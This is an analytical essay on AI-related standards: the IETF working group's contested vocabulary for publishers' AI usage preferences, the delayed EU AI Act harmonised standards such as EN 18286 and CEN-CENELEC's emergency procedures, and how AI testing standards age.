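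In September 2024 the Internet Architecture Board, which does long-term planning alongside the IETF, invited publishers, AI companies and civil society groups to a two-day workshop in Washington. Nottingham and Krishnan (2026) write in *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* that participants quickly agreed the existing opt-outs served nobody well. One participant said, "robots.txt is broken and we broke it". Participants also thought a complex vocabulary would probably fail, and they wanted to leave enforcement, auditing and registries for later.

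The workshop identified a difficulty that later troubled the working group. A crawler can read a preference when it fetches a page, but once a developer has trained a model on that page, the developer can't remove the page's influence from a particular answer. To honor a preference such as "no military uses", a developer has to exclude the page from its general-purpose model or train separate models for different sets of preferences.

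The IETF then moved quickly. According to the history in *AI Preferences (aipref)*, the IETF approved the group's charter on 7 January 2025, seven weeks after the proposal. The charter called for a vocabulary of preferences and a way to attach them to content, in robots.txt or in the headers that a server sends with each page. Both were due by the end of August 2025, whereas the median IETF document takes more than three years.

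### The failed last call and the redesign

At a meeting in Brussels in April 2025, the group agreed to start with a very simple vocabulary. In June its chairs, Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan, still expected to meet the August date or miss it only slightly (IETF, *Progress on AI Preferences*, 2025).

The dispute began over a category called AI Use, for content that a trained model reads while answering a question. A design team argued about it in London in mid-July. Open Future (2025), in *IEFT AI preferences working group*, describes the two sides as "irreconcilable". Paul Keller of Open Future, a European policy group, co-edits the vocabulary, so the group is close to the events but not neutral. The editors kept the category, but on 8 August the chairs told them to remove it. The chairs saw no path to agreement on it in the foreseeable future and wanted to ship the rest.

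The working group last call opened on 4 September 2025 and ran for two weeks. Several participants raised fundamental objections, and five days after the call closed, the IETF moved both deadlines to August 2026. The group redesigned the vocabulary in Zürich in early October. In November, the editors opened their slides for the IETF session in Montreal by admitting that the work had turned out to be "pretty difficult". IETF's *Session Summary* (2025) describes the group as "back to square one", though this account is AI-generated and the group offers it only for convenience.

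The second deadline passed too. On 19 August 2026 the editors posted a shorter draft that covered only training and search. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) warns in capitals that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS", in whole or in part. The editors' 14 September draft restored AI Use and kept the warning. The companion draft on attaching preferences had lapsed by July because the editors had not renewed it within six months.

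The group met online on 21 October and booked sessions at IETF 127, in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. On 6 November, before IETF 127 began, Nottingham was polling the IETF mailing list about another meeting in February 2027.

| Stage | Training | AI answers | Search | Catch-all category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 draft | Any AI model, with generative models as a subset | AI Use | Yes | Automated Processing |
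| Last call, September 2025 | Same | None | Yes | Automated Processing |
| Zürich proposal, October 2025 | Foundation models | AI Output | Part of AI Output | Disputed |
| Toronto meeting, April 2026 | Any AI model | Under discussion as AI Input | Separate | None |
| August 2026 draft | Generative models | None | Separate | None |
| September 2026 draft | Generative models | AI Use | Separate, and overrides the others | None |

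### What the group disagrees about

Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, raised the most influential objection in the last call. He thought the draft tied its categories to particular technologies, when publishers mostly care about what a company does with their work. Nottingham's *Re: WG Last Call* (2025) reproduces the objection in full.

He imagined a system that collects the same pages as today's models but trains on only a few. It answers users' questions by looking up the relevant pages in its store. A newspaper would lose readers to this system just as it would to a model trained on all its articles. But under the draft, the lookup would not count as AI training because it doesn't change the model, so a company's compliance would depend on an engineering choice that readers and publishers never see.

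Rescorla suggested sorting uses by their effect on the publisher. They range from indexing, which sends readers to the original page, to substitution, where the service produces something people read instead. Summaries fall in between, because they replace part of an article but often link to it. He admitted these categories would probably be harder to define than the ones in the draft.

The chairs largely accepted the criticism. In the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), they wrote that AI is a technique and not a purpose. They compared a preference about whether someone may use AI on a page to one about whether they may use the Python programming language on it.

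The Zürich proposal therefore shifted the focus from a system's inputs towards its outputs. Its new category, AI Output, covered using a page to generate anything that an AI system presents to its clients. Companies could do what they liked internally, including some training, as long as the results respected the preference. This seemed to directly address the fear of substitution.

The AI Output definition lasted only a few months. Because a "client" might be another program, the definition again depended on the internal workings it was supposed to ignore. If an AI agent read a page and passed its notes to a second company's agent, nobody could say where the duty to respect the preference ended. The editors also asked how a system could use a page internally without the page affecting its output, and how to test for a violation. In Montreal, participants came to see the text as a distraction,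 and by March 2026 the group had removed most of the contested terms. According to minutes from IETF (2026), Nottingham told a meeting that month that AI Output had seemed promising in Zürich but had drawn criticism ever since.

Search caused a different problem. Publishers want to refuse AI training and still appear in search results, but search companies told the group that they both use and train AI models to produce those results. If refusing training covers every model, a publisher could drop out of search by accident, but if search is exempt, someone has to define what counts as search. A list of links clearly does, but it is less clear whether a translated excerpt or a headline rewritten by the search engine does.

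One point of dispute in Toronto was the word "verbatim". The Zürich text had allowed only exact excerpts, which seemed to exclude translation and text-to-speech for people with disabilities. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a 75% to 25% poll of the room in favor of removing the word. In the September draft, a search service must link to the original and may show excerpts that help users judge whether a result is relevant, but summaries don't count as search.

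### A worked example

The editors illustrate the format with `train-ai=y, search=n`. A publisher who writes this allows AI companies to train generative models on a page but asks search engines not to list it. The line leaves out AI Use, so that preference is "unknown" under Keller and Thomson's rules. They take no position on what a company should do in that case.

Most publishers would want something closer to the reverse, `train-ai=n, search=y`. Because search overrides the other categories, a search company could still train a model on the page if the model only helped people find pages, but it could not use that model in a chatbot.

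If the site's owner puts the editors' example in robots.txt but the server sends a different preference in the header for one article, the two are combined category by category. A single refusal overrides any number of permissions, and a permission applies if there is no refusal.

| Signal | AI Training | AI Use | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt: `train-ai=y, search=n` | Allowed | Unknown | Refused |
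| Header: `train-ai=n, ai-use=y, search=y` | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Combined | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

Under the combined result, a chatbot may use the article to answer questions but a search engine may not list it, which matches neither signal. The rule preserves every refusal, but it also lets anyone who can attach a signal cancel someone else's permission, and a company often can't tell who attached a signal. A contract between the publisher and the company would probably override the signals.

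A small syntax error can also cancel a publisher's refusal. If the publisher types `search="n"`, with quotation marks, the preference becomes unknown, and no error message appears.

Programmers can check all these rules with a few test files, and the conflict rule stayed the same between the August and September drafts. The group has spent its time on what the three labels mean. In that respect the vocabulary is more like a standard for behaviour than a data format.

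### Where the time went

The group already had most of the features that reformers want slower standards bodies to adopt. Its IETF charter kept the work narrow by excluding enforcement, crawler identification, registries and audits. The editors started from a proposal that Open Future had already written, much as NIST hopes to give committees a developed draft to start from. The group met in Brussels, Zürich and Toronto and held online sessions, in addition to the IETF's three regular meetings a year.

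The group also used small design teams and a public list of open issues. When Rescorla sent his objection, Nottingham split it into eight numbered issues within four hours. The July 2025 minutes in IETF's *AI Preferences* describe the group's aim as something good enough to ship quickly.

The two-week last call took up about 2% of the time between the charter and early December 2026. The group would be hardly any further along if the IETF had abolished it.

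Some of the delay was still procedural. Nottingham complained in March 2026 that the group made progress at its interim meetings but little between them. EDRLab, a European non-profit that works on digital publishing and took part in Toronto, describes discussions running at the same time by email, on the issue list and in meeting chat. Anyone could join a thread at any time and build support for a different idea. EDRLab also found remote participation hard for people who aren't native English speakers. A stricter agenda and fewer channels might well have saved some months.

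But the group kept returning to the same question under different names. The chairs removed AI Use in August 2025, and it returned in October as AI Output. It was gone again by March 2026. People then discussed it in Toronto as AI Input, and it was back as AI Use in September. Meeting more often would have brought the group to that question sooner but would not have resolved it.

Polls didn't settle the disagreement either. Participants at the Toronto meeting strongly preferred a broad definition of training that covered any AI model. The August draft covered only models that generate content, much like the narrower option the participants had rejected.

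The reason seems to be that the three main interests want incompatible things. According to Open Future, many publishers think the damage from training has already happened and care more about AI answers, which may take away their readers. AI developers have mostly favoured a vocabulary limited to training. Advocates for users worry that a broad category would let publishers block screen readers, translation or research. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Noble (2026) defends automated access to public information as a central benefit of an open internet.

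The chairs tried removing the disputed category to speed up the work. This gave AI developers roughly the vocabulary they wanted but left out what mattered most to publishers. Open Future predicted that publishers would respond by refusing all automated processing except search, which would defeat the purpose of having specific categories.

The editors leave it to each recipient whether to follow the signals. But the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to follow robots.txt, and some participants expect regulators to treat any IETF vocabulary the same way. Open Future replies that the code's commitment applies only to training. Even so, the stakes are higher for people who expect a voluntary signal to become law, and they will negotiate over it as if it already were law.

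### Two earlier web signals

Robots.txt itself took far longer, 28 years, to become a standard. Software engineer Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, and search engines soon adopted it as a convention. An early attempt to standardise it lapsed in the 1990s. Google and Koster brought it back to the IETF in 2019, and it became an RFC in September 2022.

For about 25 of those years, the delay did little harm. Site owners wanted visitors, search engines wanted pages, and neither gained from crawlers that overloaded a server. Nottingham and Krishnan call this relationship "symbiotic" and contrast it with AI training, where publishers may get nothing back. Without a standard, crawlers interpreted some rules differently, but people still used the file.

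Do Not Track was a browser setting that asked sites not to follow a user from site to site. The browser sent this signal as a single digit with each request. Firefox had the setting in early 2011, before W3C set up a working group that September. The format was trivial, so the group mostly argued about what counted as tracking and what a site had to do when it received the signal.

Advertisers stood to lose money by obeying the Do Not Track signal. When Microsoft announced in 2012 that its next browser would send the signal by default, advertisers objected that a default was not a user's choice. The main American advertising alliance left the W3C working group in September 2013. W3C published a candidate recommendation in 2015, but after more than seven years of work, advertisers still had no reason to agree. W3C closed the group in January 2019 without a final Recommendation because too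 few companies had implemented the specification.

Economically, the AI Preferences group looks more like Do Not Track. A company that honours a refusal loses data that its rivals may still collect, and the publisher can't easily check whether it has complied. Two differences could help. Publishers write their own signals, so the argument about defaults is less of a threat, and some AI companies have now promised to honour at least a refusal to allow training.

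### What publishers and AI companies did meanwhile

Without waiting for the IETF, publishers wrote separate robots.txt rules for each AI crawler, changed their terms of service, put up paywalls and blocked crawlers' network addresses. Some fought AI companies in court. Other groups produced their own vocabularies, such as Really Simple Licensing, which has separate terms for AI answers and for indexing.

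At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a shared way to refuse AI training. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had posted the proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, to the group's mailing list on 30 October, nine days after the group's October meeting. The proposal keeps the existing robots.txt grammar. A site owner writes an ordinary rule but puts the name of a purpose, such as AI training, where the name of a crawler would normally go. No working group has adopted the document.

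The signal will save publishers some work, because one rule now reaches four large companies. OpenAI, in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, describes it as voluntary and promises to implement it in the coming months, alongside its existing controls. But the companies don't all give it the same meaning. OpenAI describes a preference about training foundation models, while at Google the signal will also cover grounding, where the Gemini model looks up pages to support an answer (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). Microsoft will stop honouring two older tags as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027, so publishers who still rely on them then will lose an opt-out that works today.

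*What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) criticises the announcements for not explaining how the product changes relate to the unfinished standards work and to policy debates about search and competition. The criticism is fair, because a shared rule for training does not resolve the dispute over AI answers. Four companies agreed on the part of the vocabulary that developers had found easiest to accept.

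### Whether the failed last call was a success

On a more favourable reading, the last call worked as a review should, by exposing a gap in the September 2025 draft. If the IETF had approved that draft, a company could have obeyed a publisher's refusal to allow AI training and still used AI to look up the publisher's articles and write substitutes for them. The publisher could have prevented this only by refusing all automated processing, a category so broad that it included a crawler reading a page to find links.

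The draft could also have hurt publishers who used it carelessly. Rescorla called the AI training category "a trap for the unwary", because many people who objected only to generative AI would refuse the whole category and so exclude useful applications too. Once publishers had copied the labels into robots.txt files across the web, the IETF could hardly have changed the labels' meaning. A body more concerned with its deadline might have published the draft anyway.

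This argument is convincing about September 2025, and it's a good reason to keep an open review even for a small, urgent standard. It is a weaker argument for long reviews. Rescorla objected five days after the last call opened, so a one-week review would have been enough to catch the fault.

Haste had also caused part of the problem. The July 2025 draft included AI Use, which would have covered a system that looks up articles and writes answers from them. To ship sooner, the chairs took it out less than four weeks before the last call.

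The year of redesign that followed is harder to defend. The group did improve the definitions by dropping the catch-all category, excluding models used only for tasks such as sorting spam, and defining search much more precisely. But the August 2026 draft again covered only training and search, which left the same gap for AI answers. In September the editors closed that gap by restoring the category that the chairs had removed 13 months earlier. They still haven't settled whether a user who pastes a link into a chatbot has "directly provided" the page.

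## Can steps be skipped without losing legitimacy? The European AI Act standards

The chairs of the IETF group tried to save time by dropping a disputed category from their draft. In October 2025, after missing two deadlines for the EU AI Act standards, CEN and CENELEC kept the subjects but adopted emergency rules that allow them to skip steps in the procedure. The first of the standards, EN 18286, took legal effect a year later, but it had gone through those steps.

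### What companies gain from a harmonised standard

The AI Act sets out the duties for high-risk AI systems in general terms. Articles 9 to 15 cover subjects such as risk management, data, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to run a quality management system. As with construction products, regulators must presume that a company complies if it follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith, chair of the AIQI Consortium, writes that companies cannot plan their assessments until they know which standards will give this presumption, and when.

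Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act, and the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements matched there. If a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows EN 18286, regulators will presume that its quality management meets Article 17. The company still has to prove in some other way that its training data was suitable and that a person can overrule the ranking. EN 18286 covers only one of the ten subjects that the Commission requested, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates its effect when it claims that the standard "changes everything".

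EN 18286 does cover that subject broadly. It treats quality as compliance with every duty the Act places on providers. The enquiry draft, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, has clauses on changing a system after release, monitoring it in use and reporting serious incidents. The draft puts the procedure for consulting affected people about fundamental rights in an annex that gives guidance but sets no requirements. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it names no particular model, so it should go out of date slowly.

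### Two deadlines that nobody was likely to meet

The Commission first asked for the standards on 22 May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. That left about 23 months to cover ten subjects, whereas the quickest of the six ISO/IEC standards on AI took 34 months to cover one. The EU also did not adopt the final text of the AI Act until June 2024, so for the first year the experts were writing requirements for a law that could still change.

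In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC told the Commission that the work was significantly late. The Commission replaced its standardisation request the following June, partly to match the final law and partly because it accepted that the subjects were "technically complex and novel". The new version, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), set a deadline of 31 August 2025, which was 69 days away. None of the European drafts written for the request had started an enquiry by then, and the enquiry on EN 18286 alone took 84 days.

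Slides from JTC 21, the joint committee writing the standards, give August 2026 as the new deadline, whereas the Commission's decision gives August 2025 for both the standards and the final report. The committee prepared the slides for a working party of national governments, and the Council of the EU circulated them as *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, counts both the April and August 2025 deadlines as missed. Missing them is weak evidence about the committee's performance, because no comparable project had finished as quickly as the April deadline required and nobody could have met the August one.

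### From request to citation

The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). That was 1,241 days, or almost 41 months, after the first request. At 2025's pace, one leading developer would make about 19 significant releases in that time.

| Period | Days | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 to 3 December 2024 | 561 | Before the project's recorded start |
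| 3 December 2024 to 14 October 2025 | 315 | The working group writes and agrees a draft |
| 14 to 30 October 2025 | 16 | Preparation for the enquiry |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | 84 | Enquiry |
| 22 January to 11 June 2026 | 140 | Answering comments, then the formal vote |
| 11 June to 14 October 2026 | 125 | Publication, the Commission's decision and citation |

The start date comes from *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the project record kept by DIN, the German standards body. JTC 21 may have begun serious work earlier. If the date is roughly right, 45% of the time had passed before the project existed. Much of that time was probably spent arguing over whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve as the quality management standard, which delayed the start by more than a year.

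Once under way, the EN 18286 project was quick for its field. It took about 18 months from its recorded start to the end of the formal vote and roughly 20 months to publication, compared with 34 for the quickest of the ISO/IEC standards. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists the standard as published in July 2026. Sources differ slightly on the approval date. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) puts it in June, when the vote closed, while Digital Policy Alert records adoption on 12 July, presumably a later formal step.

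### The October 2025 measures

By autumn 2025, CEN and CENELEC had shortened their administrative processing and found more staff for the work. On 30 September, their Technical Boards, which oversee all their standards projects, stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unconnected with the AI Act request until the requested standards had been through enquiry and the working group responsible had dealt with the comments. Between 14 and 16 October, the Boards adopted a package meant to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls the package exceptional and temporary.

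| Measure | Safeguard lost or weakened | Safeguard kept |
|---|---|---|
| A small group of already active experts finishes six of the most delayed drafts | The working group's control over the text | The working group sees each draft and can comment before the enquiry |
| No formal vote if the enquiry is positive | National members' second vote | The enquiry vote, open to all national members |
| Comments from a positive enquiry wait for the next version | The chance to correct the text before publication | JTC 21 starts on the next version straight after publication |

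The leaders of several of the projects objected within days. On 23 October MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported their letter asking CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus-building process. They argued that handing late drafts to handpicked experts broke the two bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. Their objection would be hard to dismiss, because they were leading the work and understood the deadline.

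CEN and CENELEC answered the same day. According to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025), they defended the departure from normal practice as exceptional and necessary for timely delivery. They also stressed that the drafting group would only consolidate texts, that working groups would still see them, and that anyone could respond to the enquiry. They did not explain in the statement who would choose the experts, or what would happen if a working group disliked the consolidated text.

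The law firm CMS describes the faster procedure as relying on existing rules, while the project leaders thought it broke them. They may have had different measures in mind. Skipping the final vote is not unusual, and ISO and IEC also do it when a draft passes its enquiry without technical changes, but taking a draft away from the group writing it is a bigger step.

The working groups seem to have kept more control than the announcement implied. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which a JTC 21 task group reviews, reports that the committee's chair wrote an implementation plan to take account of the experts' concerns. That winter, members of the working group on trustworthiness could still ask for an editor's answers to their comments to be reconsidered, and the group produced the final version. The timetable was tight, though, especially for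 volunteers. The editor's revision of one draft went out in December, and requests for reconsideration were due by 4 January.

### Which cut costs the most

Skipping the formal vote probably matters least of the three measures, though it sounds the most serious. If the text doesn't change after the enquiry, the same national members would only be voting again on the same words. The larger loss is that nobody has to address their comments before the standard is published.

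Suppose a national committee supports a draft on logging but notices that one clause lets companies delete records too soon. Normally it can vote yes, attach a comment and expect an answer before the final vote. Under the October measures, a yes vote helps to publish the draft with the faulty clause in it. The committee's surest way to get the clause corrected is to vote no and hope that enough others do the same, so measures intended to speed up approval give careful members a reason to vote against drafts they otherwise support.

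Correcting a faulty clause could take about a year. EN 18286 took 349 days to go from the opening of its enquiry to citation, and a revised version might take as long even if JTC 21 had the new text ready on the day the old one came out. Until then, a regulator would have to presume that a company following the faulty clause complied with the law.

The Commission can still intervene, because a standard has no such effect until the Commission cites it. As the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, officials review the substance of each published standard before deciding whether to cite it. They can also cite only part of a standard. In November 2025 the Commission told JTC 21 that it would check every requested standard before the enquiry as well. This earlier check should catch a draft that contradicts the Act, but it is less likely to catch one that fits the Act and would be unworkable for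 a small company. Comments from national committees are good at finding that sort of problem.

### Did EN 18286 skip the formal vote?

EN 18286 did not skip the formal vote. The announcement of the October measures could give the impression that it did, because it names EN 18286 as the next standard to enter enquiry. The standard also did not need a drafting group, because its working group had unanimously agreed the text on 14 October 2025, the day the Technical Boards began their meeting.

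The enquiry ran for 12 weeks. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that national members could vote and comment, while 17 partner and liaison organisations could only comment. The public could also comment through their national standards bodies, although some countries closed their consultations before the overall deadline.

ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed the enquiry vote, missing both the threshold for the number of national members in favour and the one weighted by their countries' populations. The draft drew 1,288 comments. The formal vote can be skipped only after a positive enquiry, so the ordinary procedure applied. The project editor proposed an answer to every comment, and the working group set aside 2 to 6 March 2026 in London to go through the contested answers. The catalogue entry for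 EN 18286 records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June.

A whole working group had agreed unanimously, but three months later the national members rejected its text. This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on small drafting groups. Agreement among the people who write a standard is evidently not enough to show that the countries voting on it agree, and agreement within a smaller, selected group would show even less. National members haven't published their reasons, so it isn't clear how many objected to the substance and how many voted no simply to get their comments answered.

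The episode also partly supports CEN and CENELEC, because their measures kept the enquiry, which exposed the disagreement. But if the draft had passed narrowly, they could have published it with hundreds of comments unanswered. Dealing with the comments and holding the vote took 140 days, which is 11% of the time since the Commission's request and about as long as one developer takes to make two releases. That seems worthwhile for a text with legal force.

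### The other nine subjects

By July 2026 JTC 21 had published EN 18286 and a standard the Commission had not requested, on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The same working group was responsible for the ethicists' standard and the late drafts on trustworthiness. The pause on new projects therefore looks sensible, and it did not take away anyone's vote.

Three CEN-CENELEC drafts reached enquiry in May 2026: *AI Risk Management* (2026), the logging part of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the cybersecurity specifications in *Artificial intelligence* (2026). European Parliament Research found on 21 October that every requested standard except EN 18286 was still in development, and none of those appears to have been published since.

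| Requested subject | Main drafts | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry, from May 2026 |
| Data governance and quality | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development. JTC 21 aimed to send both to the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1, ISO/IEC 24970 | Enquiry from May 2026. The ISO/IEC enquiry closed in February |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
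| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281 on computer vision, ISO/IEC 23282 on language | In development |
| Robustness | Formerly part of prEN 18229-2 | In development. The working group finished a text in early 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry, from May 2026 |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

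In February 2026, one part of the trustworthiness drafts covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and another covered accuracy and robustness. By July, logging, transparency and human oversight each had a separate part, and Luxembourg's list of major projects no longer included a general draft on accuracy and robustness. Splitting the text may have let logging go ahead while the experts kept working on the rest.

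The emergency timetable also slipped. In late 2025, JTC 21 expected the draft on logging, transparency and oversight to enter enquiry on 23 January 2026 and the draft on conformity assessment to follow by February. The first entered enquiry about four months late, and the second was still in development in July.

The three enquiries that started in May would have closed between late July and late August if they lasted 12 weeks, like the one on EN 18286. Drafts with a positive result could then have been published without a formal vote. None had been published by 21 October, possibly because the drafts failed, the experts chose to answer comments anyway, or processing takes time. No requested standard is known to have been published through the emergency route yet, so it is too early to judge how well the route works.

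### Moving the law to fit the standards

The duties for high-risk systems in listed fields, such as hiring and education, were due to start on 2 August 2026. With standards on nine subjects unfinished, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

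The Official Journal published the regulation, dated 8 July 2026, on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. A footnote in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) dates Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June, so the adoption date of 29 May given by European Parliament Research can't be right.

The regulation cites late standards as only one of the reasons, along with the lack of common specifications and guidance, and the slow appointment of national authorities and of the organisations that assess compliance. Even if JTC 21 had finished on time, some countries might not have had a regulator ready to enforce the duties.

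The Commission first proposed, in November 2025, that the duties start only once standards and other support were available, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The final regulation sets fixed dates instead, which seems better because it gives companies less to gain from a slow committee.

EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, a draft has to enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 to be ready for 2 December 2027, and the drafts from May would be ready in April or May 2027. A draft that passed its enquiry and skipped both the comments and the formal vote could save up to 140 days, so the pressure to use this shortcut will grow over the next few months. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend it again.

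The delay will leave some high-risk systems permanently exempt from the new duties. A company that has lawfully put a system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A biased hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore escape duties that would have applied to it under the old timetable. AI products that change often benefit less from this exemption, though much will depend on what regulators count as a significant change.

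The regulation also adds to the committee's future work by requiring the Commission to request further standards for products covered by both the AI Act and older product laws. These are supposed to build on the AI Act standards, only one of which has been cited. The regulation also lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form of quality management, previously open only to the very smallest, which makes EN 18286 less important for them.

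Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that Brussels has only given itself more time, because the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and moving a deadline doesn't change that. Whether or not the Act is too strict, another 16 months may not be enough if the experts don't know how to turn a duty into something a company can check.

### Other reasons the standards are late

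When the Commission addressed JTC 21 in November 2025, it blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The committee did not lack people, since about 200 from 22 European countries had registered for that meeting. In its own slides from two months earlier, JTC 21 described a slightly different problem: strong interest had brought in many experts who had never drafted a standard.

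Both accounts could be true. An engineer may know a great deal about testing models but not how to write a requirement that an auditor can check, while an experienced drafter may know little about bias. People were also spread unevenly across the groups. The group writing about datasets was still asking for contributions while the risk management group worked through more than 400 requests for reconsideration. If one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees was right that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable, someone who joined when the Act became law in August 2024 would have been ready around February 2026. Training would help, and the French standards body is preparing some with EU money, but in December 2025 it was still asking members what they needed. A small drafting group avoids the problem by leaving newcomers out, which is quick but excludes some of the people who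 had made the committee more representative.

The subject matter is probably a bigger obstacle. The Commission wants the standards to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", meaning methods based on consolidated findings and accepted as good practice in the field. But Smith points out that parts of the Act call for standards where no state of the art exists. A likely example is judging whether a risk to fundamental rights is acceptable, where a committee has to invent a method as well as agree on it.

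International standards were of limited help, because the Commission's request allows them as a basis only if they are compatible with the Act's aims and definitions. The request was hard to meet even without that problem. JTC 21's experts finished a version of the cybersecurity draft in autumn 2025, but the Commission sent back a list of improvements that led to a comprehensive rewrite. Dropping a vote would not have made that draft acceptable. The risk management group saved time by setting aside contributions to a catalogue of risks and making the catalogue a separate project for 2026. That cut was less controversial than the October measures, but it leaves companies with a procedure for managing risks and less help identifying them.

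European standards have also run late in fields that change much more slowly than AI. Smith gives several examples:

- For medical devices, delays in harmonised standards led regulators and companies to fall back on other standards that represent the state of the art. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193 of 28 January 2026* (2026) was still amending the list of harmonised standards, for products such as neurosurgical implants, more than four years after the original decision of 2021.
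- For radio equipment, there were no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025. Nearly all manufacturers had to plan on paying an outside assessor when they might otherwise have checked their own products.
- For cement, the revision of the main standard, EN 197-1, has dragged on for more than a decade.

The cement example is the most telling because neither rapid technical change nor inexperience with the product can explain the delay. It suggests that the European system has trouble producing harmonised standards whatever the subject. Still, Smith chose these cases because they were late, so they can't show how often standards arrive on time. The radio example suggests that if the AI standards miss December 2027, companies could still comply, but at a higher price.

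### General-purpose models

All of this concerns high-risk systems. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, even though the Act's chapter on them has applied since August 2025. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

If the Commission made such a request in January 2027, and the work took as long as EN 18286 did, the first standard would take effect in May 2030. EN 18286 was arguably an easy case, since companies have run quality management systems for decades and the text doesn't depend on how any model works. A standard for frontier models would also have to specify which capabilities to test for and how much risk to accept.

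## Can tests of model behaviour be standardised before they go out of date?

If a European standard for general-purpose models took effect in May 2030, some of its text could already be three years old. The definitions might still be usable, but test questions from 2027 almost certainly wouldn't be. A testing standard can contain four layers: vocabulary, management process, test method, and the specific test with its pass mark. The more specific layers go out of date sooner, but they also give more information about how a particular model behaves. A committee that includes only text that will last may therefore produce a standard that hardly constrains any model.

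### Vocabulary

ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard, has gone out of date slowly. So far, the committee has responded to new kinds of system by adding definitions without replacing the old ones. The standard's first amendment adds terms for generative AI, according to *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, a British Standards Institution page about a proposed testing standard.

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) tries to settle the vocabulary of testing. The outline defines evaluation as any documented judgement of how far something meets set criteria, and testing as evaluation that follows a strict, repeatable procedure. Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks that it suits a particular use. A developer could verify that a medical chatbot correctly answers 95% of an agreed set of questions, but a hospital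 validating it could still find that elderly patients misunderstand the answers. These distinctions don't depend on how a system works, so new models shouldn't make them obsolete.

The meaning of "red teaming" is less settled. NIST notes that some common uses of the term in AI conflict with each other and with its meaning in other fields. ISO/IEC drafts may add to the confusion. Part 7 of the ISO/IEC 42119 testing series covers red teaming for every type of AI system, but the proposal for part 8 limits the term to attacks made through prompts. That excludes data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the training data, and model inversion, where an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. A buyer who asked for "red teaming to ISO/IEC 42119" could get either version.

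### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 belongs to the management layer. India adopted its text without deviations as Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). An organisation that wants to comply has to:

1. decide which of its activities the management system covers, and write an AI policy
2. set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones
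3. assess the consequences of each risk and, where applicable, its likelihood, and compare the result with the criteria
4. choose controls, check them against a reference list of 38, and justify what it includes and leaves out
5. get management to approve the plan and accept the risks that remain
6. audit itself, review the results and correct what went wrong

The organisation repeats the risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever someone proposes a significant change. A new model can create a lot of work for the organisation without requiring new text from the committee, which is the main reason a process standard goes out of date slowly. In 2026, European standards bodies were still adopting the 2023 text, as the Slovenian edition shows.

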